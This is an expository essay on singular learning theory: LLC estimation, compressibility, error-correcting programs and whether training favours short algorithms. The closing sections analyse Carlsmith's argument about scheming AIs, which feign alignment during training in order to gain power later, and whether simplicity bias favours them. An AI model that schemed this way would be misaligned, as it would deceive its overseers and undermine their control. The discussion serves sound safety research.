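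Another possibility is that both measurements push the network far from its trained solution. An estimate of 100 with nβ = 30 means that the sampled parameters had an average loss 3.3 nats above that of w\*, more than six times the tolerance used for quantization. Ji and colleagues observed this directly in Pythia-1B, where SGLD under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to w\* to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected almost only the term that held them there. A correlation between such an estimate and the critical level would mean that later checkpoints are more fragile under two kinds of large disturbance, but it would not measure how volume shrinks as ε goes to zero.

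### Temperature, baselines and noise

The inverse temperature β cancels out of the estimate in the ideal theory, but not in practice. Urdshals and colleagues say that the only theoretically justified setting, β = 1/log n, is too small for stable estimates in their experiments. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing nβ. A larger nβ keeps the draws near the solution and reduces bias, but the sampler moves less and its results become noisier. With a smaller nβ, the draws may move into the basin of a different solution.

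Ji and colleagues could vary the temperature without this difficulty by computing the quadratic part of the estimate directly from the curvatures. The estimate never levelled off, so no single temperature stood out as the one that gives "the" LLC. Between the two highest inverse temperatures they describe, a hundredfold increase raised the estimate roughly fifteenfold, because the model had directions of every degree of curvature and each increase brought more of them into the count.

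Urdshals and colleagues respond by keeping the settings fixed and comparing only checkpoints of the same model, assuming that any bias from the temperature does not distort these comparisons. They also treat the compression results as a check on the estimator, since a meaningless number would be unlikely to track quantization so closely. This is partly reasonable, because the estimates evidently contain information about how sensitive the models are. But the estimates and the compression results both depend on training time, which makes the check much weaker than the R² suggests.

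Comparing checkpoints has a problem of its own. The estimator subtracts the loss at w\*, on the assumption that w\* is a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training may not have reached one. The draws can then find lower losses, which pulls the estimate down and can even make it negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works with an alternative that Imai proposed in 2019:

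λ̂ = (nβ)² × variance of L(w)

The variance doesn't depend on any baseline, but it includes noise from random differences between the batches used to measure the loss. Cai therefore measures the loss several times at each parameter and subtracts the variation among the repeats. In five small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. The raw variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five networks, while the corrected variance dipped in mid-training and then rebounded. The choice of estimator can change the shape of an LLC curve over training, and the comparison with compressibility depends on that shape. Cai's version still responds to the slope of the loss as well as its geometry, so a checkpoint far from a minimum can get a large value because of the slope.

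### Measuring compressibility without the LLC

Researchers can also compress a network's file and measure its size, without estimating the LLC. The result depends heavily on which details the compressor has to preserve. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) estimates that each weight in a typical network contains about 10 to 12 bits of information when stored in 16 bits. That figure includes the information in digits that don't affect the predictions. The paper also cites an estimate that GPT-style models store only about 3.6 bits of information per parameter.

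DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measure a network's complexity by its compressed size after removing irrelevant detail. Before compressing, they round the weights and simplify the weight matrices as far as they can while keeping the loss within a set tolerance. Their files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from compressing the weights directly. Simplifying whole matrices exploits some of the degeneracy that rounding to a uniform grid misses, such as information spread across many weights.

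They applied it to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. In networks learning modular multiplication, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Training time only increases, so it can't explain this rise and fall, though it might explain the Pythia fits.

Regularisation might make trained networks more compressible. DeMoss and colleagues added noise to the weights during training and penalised weight matrices that spread their information over many components. Both push a network towards weights that their compressor handles well. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their complexity stayed high. Weight decay, which only keeps the weights small, was not enough to guarantee low complexity, because a network can still store information in the precise values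 of small weights.

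## Simple programs and short programs

Outside statistics, the usual formal measure of simplicity is program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer. People call both this and the learning coefficient measures of description length, but Murfet argued in *Simple versus short* (March 2024) that the two can differ. If two programs give the same answers, the Bayesian posterior can give more probability to the one that recovers better from errors, even if it isn't the shorter one.

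### Noisy codes

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of instructions. For each combination of tape symbol and internal state, the table gives a symbol to write, a new state and a direction to move. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine from a written copy of that machine's table, which is called its code.

Ordinary codes are discrete, so the volume law doesn't apply to them. Murfet makes the space continuous by letting the universal machine misread the code. Each entry in the table becomes a probability distribution over the values the machine might read there, and the machine draws a new value every time it reads the entry. An ordinary program is then a point in the space of noisy codes with zero chance of misreading, and it has an LLC like any other parameter. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*,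 developed this idea into a general theory, which they revised in September 2026.

Suppose a program gives the right answer when the universal machine reads it correctly, but the machine misreads one of its symbols with probability w. Let p(w) be the resulting probability of a wrong answer. Near w = 0, K is within constant factors of p². If the program never uses the symbol, p stays at zero and the symbol adds nothing to the learning coefficient λ. If a single misreading makes the answer wrong, p is about w, K scales as w², and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ.

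If the program can correct up to k misreadings of the symbol, a wrong answer requires at least k + 1 of them, so p is at most of order w^(k+1) and K is at most of order w^(2(k+1)). The symbol then adds at most 1/(2(k+1)) to λ. Murfet's original post has the weaker bound 1/(k+2), which is 1/3 instead of 1/4 when k = 1. The tighter bound follows from Murfet and Troiani's later result.

K is proportional to p² only if the data contain some noise. If the answers in the data were always right, K would be proportional to p, and each symbol's contribution to the complexity would double. Murfet and Troiani therefore assume a small error rate in the data, perhaps too small to notice. But with an error rate of one in a billion, K is still close to p until the sample reaches roughly a billion, so the doubled contributions apply to smaller samples. The ratio between the contributions of corrected and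 uncorrected symbols is the same in both cases.

### Rereading and copying

A majority vote is the simplest way to correct errors. Suppose that a program reads one symbol three times and uses the value that comes up most often. The vote fails if at least two readings are wrong, which has probability

3w²(1 − w) + w³ = 3w² − 2w³

For small w, K is proportional to w⁴, so λ = 1/4.

The program could instead store three copies of the symbol and read each one once. The copies have separate error probabilities a, b and c, and the vote fails with probability ab + bc + ca − 2abc. To keep K below ε, this probability has to be below about √ε, so a, b and c typically have to be below about ε^(1/4). The volume of the good region is proportional to ε^(3/4), which gives λ = 3/4.

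| Method | Chance of a wrong value | λ | λ log₂ n for a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, read once | w | 1/2 | 10.0 bits |
| One copy, read three times | 3w² − 2w³ | 1/4 | 5.0 bits |
| Three copies, each read once | ab + bc + ca − 2abc | 3/4 | 14.9 bits |

Both votes tolerate one error, but rereading the symbol halves λ, while copying it raises λ by half. With five readings λ falls to 1/6, and with five copies it rises to 5/6. Measured by λ, a program therefore becomes simpler when it reads the same symbol repeatedly and more complex when its code contains extra copies of that symbol.

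These figures assume that the universal machine never misreads the voting instructions. If the vote needs j unprotected symbols, they add at most j/2 to λ, while three readings lower λ by only 1/4 for each symbol they protect. If each of the j symbols adds the full 1/2, the vote lowers λ overall only when it protects more than 2j symbols.

Rereading also helps only because each misreading is independent. If someone had miscopied the symbol before the program started, all three readings would give the same wrong value and λ would be 1/2 again. Neural networks are closer to this case, because a change to a weight lasts for the whole computation and affects every use of that weight in the same way. Murfet suggests that "backup heads" in transformers, which take over when another attention head fails, might be run-time error correction. But a backup head has its own weights, so it is more like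 a stored copy, and storing copies raised λ in the example above. *Simple versus short* leaves open whether neural network training favours error correction.

### Error correction across a whole program

Murfet and Troiani extend the argument to every entry in the table. They call a record of which readings went wrong an error syndrome. In place of K they study a polynomial H, the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer. K and H differ by at most constant factors near a correct program, so they have the same λ. Counts of the error syndromes that change the answer determine all of H's derivatives at the program. The second derivatives, for example, are

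∂²H / ∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 E[ Aᵢ(x) Aⱼ(x) ]

where Aᵢ(x) is the number of ways in which a single misreading of type i changes the answer on input x, and E is the average over inputs.

Suppose a program corrects any combination of up to C errors, and all the error probabilities are below δ. The probability of a wrong answer is then at most of order δ^(C+1), and H is at most of order δ^(2(C+1)). With d types of error, the region where all the error probabilities are below δ has volume proportional to δ^d, so λ would be at most d/(2(C+1)).

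No program with more than one state can correct every error, however. If the universal machine misreads the new state in the final step, there is no later step that could repair the mistake. Murfet and Troiani therefore allow errors only in a chosen set J of d_J types and set the probability of every other error to zero. Their bound is

λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C+1))

where λ_J is the LLC of this restricted model. If J contains every type of error, C is 0 and the bound is just d/2, which holds for any program.

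Murfet and Troiani's main example is a machine called detectA, which accepts a string of As and Bs if the string contains an A. It starts in the state "reject" and moves right past any B. When it reads an A, it switches to "accept" and stays where it is. With three tape symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, the table has six rows and there are 30 types of error. Murfet and Troiani run the machine for two steps on all six strings of one or two letters.

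For 24 of the 30 types, a single error never changes the answer, but two errors together can. For example, on the input A, the universal machine might misread one entry and write a B over the A, then misread the instruction for a B in the "accept" state and end in "reject". So C = 1 for these 24 types, and λ is at most 6 instead of 12 when no other errors can occur.

The other six types can each change an answer alone, and together they contribute 3 to λ. The matrix of second derivatives has rank 4, which would imply a contribution of only 2. Its rank is below six because three of the types cause errors only on the input BA, so their effects are proportional to one another. A rise in one could then cancel a fall in another, which makes two directions look flat. But at the error-free program these probabilities are already zero and cannot fall, so all six have to be small.

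Some of the benefit of error correction remains when all 30 types of error can occur. If the six harmful error probabilities are below δ² and the other 24 are below δ, the chance of a wrong answer is of order δ² and H is of order δ⁴. The volume of this region is proportional to δ³⁶, because the six contribute 12 to the exponent and the others contribute 24. The LLC of detectA is therefore at most 36/4 = 9, compared with 15 from the general bound.

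These are upper bounds, so they don't show which of two correct programs gets more posterior weight. Murfet and Troiani also examine a second machine for the same task, but compare the two in only one direction, where the curvature is identical. The voting example is clearer evidence that different methods of computing the same function can get different posterior weight.

### Two kinds of description length

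In 2024 Murfet warned against presuming a fundamental link between the Bayesian simplicity bias of neural networks and any simple notion of description length. The 2025 coding theorem doesn't contradict this, because it uses "description length" to mean the negative logarithm of a parameter volume, not the length of a program's text.

The theorem's code assigns one codeword to all programs that always give the same answers. The length of that codeword depends mainly on the lowest λ among them, because the programs with that λ account for most of the volume. If a space of noisy codes contains a program that rereads its symbols, the function that program computes can have a short codeword even though the program's text is long.

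A similar but smaller effect occurs with discrete programs. Soares (2022), in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, proposes counting every program that computes a function, weighting each by 2^(−length). Two 17-bit programs then make a function as simple as one 16-bit program would. Commenters pointed out that this measure differs from the length of the shortest program by at most a constant for each programming language, though one disputed this for infinite sequences. With continuous parameters, the gap can grow with the amount of data. For example, rereading a symbol saves five bits at a million samples and ten at a trillion.

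Changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable result for λ. They describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up its result in a table instead of running it. Errors in the skipped part would have no effect, so that part would add nothing to λ. They also expect most other ways of making programs continuous to lack the close link between geometry and computation that theirs has. The particular savings from error correction may therefore not carry over to neural networks.

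### Does training favour short algorithms?

Researchers use ideas about simplicity to predict what kind of system training will produce. According to one argument, training favours short algorithms because the posterior favours low λ, low λ means a short description, and gradient training resembles the posterior. Some people also argue that this makes deceptive AI systems more likely, because an algorithm for deception could be shorter than one for the intended behaviour.

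The theorem that the posterior gives more weight to low λ applies to large samples. At a million samples, rereading one symbol changes the odds by a factor of only about 32, which the prior or the constant terms could easily cancel. Murfet and Troiani expect such lower-order terms to matter when the hypotheses are programs.

Some sceptics accept the theorem but doubt that it reveals much about neural networks. The idea that simple functions take up more parameter space is decades old and doesn't depend on algebraic geometry. The theory adds a description of the limit as ε goes to zero, where the most singular points dominate. On the cross x²y², it favours the centre over other points that give exactly the same function, which makes no difference to generalisation. The sceptics also point out that networks still work when their weights have low precision, although rounding prevents ε from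 getting arbitrarily small. Murfet thinks the posterior can behave as if the weights were continuous until there are enough data to tell neighbouring values apart, much as differential equations describe sound in a solid made of atoms.

The inference from low λ to a short algorithm is weaker. Murfet, James Clift and James Wallbridge proved in 2021 that a program's length gives an upper bound on its LLC, because unused symbols are degenerate directions. In *Proof idea*, Bushnaq (2025) sketches a similar result for transformers that feed their outputs back in as inputs. Some layers would simulate a universal machine and others would store its program. A shorter program would leave more weights free to vary, so it would occupy a larger volume of weight space. Bayesian learning would then resemble Solomonoff induction with limits on program length, running time and memory. Solomonoff induction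 averages the predictions of all programs and counts shorter ones more heavily.

In the discussion of Bushnaq's proposal, Murfet objected that Kolmogorov complexity usually enters through the prior, which affects only the constant terms, whereas λ multiplies log n. Bushnaq replied that the architecture creates the bias, even with a uniform prior over weights. They agreed that the result would be an upper bound on λ, since a network might make the same predictions in a simpler way than by simulating a universal machine. Bushnaq called the post an early sketch and expected circuit size to be the relevant measure for networks that don't feed their outputs back in.

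So a short program implies a low λ, but the argument about training depends on the converse, that a low λ implies a short program. Murfet offers a partial converse. Each halving of the excess loss takes about λ bits, so with λ = 10, refining a rough parameter until its excess loss is a million times smaller takes about 200 bits. But this leaves out the bits needed to describe the rough parameter, which may already contain most of the algorithm.

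The evidence that training resembles the posterior is mixed. Bushnaq regards stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to Bayesian learning that takes little compute, but gives parity as an exception. In this task, a learner sees strings of bits and has to predict whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd. With 100 positions there are 2^100 possible subsets. Each random example rules out about half of those remaining, so an ideal Bayesian learner needs little more than 100 examples. Gradient descent gets almost no guidance, because a nearly correct guess at the subset predicts no better than chance.

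Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the volume of the region around a trained network in which its behaviour stays similar. Overfitted networks that generalised badly had smaller regions. This would be expected if training samples solutions by volume, but it doesn't show that volume is why training finds the better ones. By contrast, Shaw et al. found that their description-length objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well on an algorithmic task, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

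*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines the last step, from short algorithms to deception. A schemer is an AI system that pretends to be aligned during training to gain power later. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had argued that many different goals would motivate scheming, so training could select a very simple one. Carlsmith points out that "simple" might refer to the length of the algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python, or to the number of parameters the network uses for it. The learning coefficient is closer to the second measure, but it can count a parameter as a fraction of one.

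Carlsmith suspects that simpler goals give schemers only a tiny advantage. A capable model already represents concepts such as honesty and reward, so adopting one as a goal mainly requires pointing to it. Even with 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Scheming also requires extra reasoning about when to cooperate or defect, which might use more parameters than the simpler goal saves.

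For an ideal Bayesian learner, however, the absolute size of the saving matters, not its share of the network. Fifty fully used parameters add 25 to λ, which at a million samples and equal loss changes the odds by a factor of 10^150. If the pointer is a fixed choice among 2^50 options, the factor is about 10^15 and doesn't grow with the data. Either factor would be decisive in an exact posterior, but the extra reasoning that scheming requires could reverse the preference just as decisively. Carlsmith's conclusion that the effect is negligible therefore depends on training being much less sensitive to small differences in complexity than the posterior is.
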